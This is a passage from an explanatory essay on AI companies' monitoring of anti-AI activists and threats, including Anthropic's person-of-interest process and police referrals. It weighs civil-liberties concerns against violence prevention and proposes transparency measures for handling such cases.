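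There was reason for concern. The attack on Altman's home had happened six weeks earlier, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Princeton group had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centers. But protests and attacks call for different responses, and a warning that treats them as one danger encourages officers to see a large, lawful crowd as a sign of violence. The FBI's rules forbid it to investigate people solely for activity that the First Amendment protects. A bulletin that described conduct, such as surveillance of an executive's home, would give officers something they could lawfully act on.

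### How Anthropic monitors threats

In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists. He called it a "pre-crime" approach and cited a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist that listed terrorism, crime and "activism" among the global threats to track. Anthropic did not answer his request for comment.

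The company told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows worrying behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process" so that it can notice escalation early. According to the Journal, the company was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that it reported to police. In a podcast interview the year before, the company's security managers said they had used Samdesk, a service that detects risks, to learn about an hour ahead that a protest would start early, and had taken an executive out through a hotel's service entrance. One manager said the aim was to move from reacting to events towards "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement".

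Boguslaw's evidence does not fully support his strongest language. Steering an executive around a protest does not interfere with the protest, and every threat assessment team tries to act before a crime. The evidence does not show whether Anthropic keeps files on peaceful campaigners, but listing activism beside terrorism gives an analyst no reason to treat them differently. Nobody outside the company knows what makes someone a person of interest, how long they remain one, or whether they can find out.

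Anthropic reports twice a year on government requests for users' data, including emergency requests. The company initiated the referrals to the San Francisco police itself, rather than in response to such a request.

### Does monitoring prevent violence?

Someone planning an attack may say so only to a chatbot, in a closed channel or in scattered public posts, and no volunteer can see all of these. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, Mauro Lubrano objects to calling such attackers lone wolves because they are part of an online "ecosystem". A company whose staff have received threats has a duty to protect them. Failing to report warning signs can be disastrous. Before the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the attacker had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had closed the account without telling the police.

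These are good arguments for investigating explicit threats, but not for watching a whole movement, where nearly everyone flagged would be harmless. The New York Police Department did something similar after 2001, when a secret unit mapped and listened in on Muslim neighbourhoods. A senior officer testified in 2012 that the unit's work had produced no leads in more than six years.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the San Francisco Standard that companies risk serious liability if they fail to report someone who goes on to commit a crime. He expects that as public hatred of the companies grows, they will report people they know the police should not be targeting. Staff may also mistake hostility for danger because the criticism is aimed at their own company.

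Monitoring systems can also outlast their original purpose. The EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that AI can identify anonymous speakers from public information and infer a person's politics or religion, and that a government agency could use it to suppress dissent. The EFF is writing about governments, but governments can obtain companies' files through tips and court orders. Anthropic has found people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran using Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

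For a campaign group, the most immediate danger of involving police or companies is that members stop reporting their concerns. Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq surveyed 300 Muslim Americans in New York and found that those who thought the police treated their community fairly were more willing to report possible terrorism. This is a correlation from one survey, which nobody has repeated among people worried about AI, but the same reasoning applies. A member who believes that a company is collecting names may not even tell the group's moderators that a friend has started asking about an executive's house.

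Companies could reduce that fear with little effort. They could publish a list of the conduct that leads them to open a file on someone or report them to the police, exclude lawful protest from that list, count the referrals they make, and delete closed cases after a fixed period. They could also give campaign groups a named security contact who agrees in advance to use a report only to assess the person concerned. Stop AI had to alert the companies about Kirchner on the day he disappeared. With a named contact, an organiser could ask for advice before a case became that urgent.
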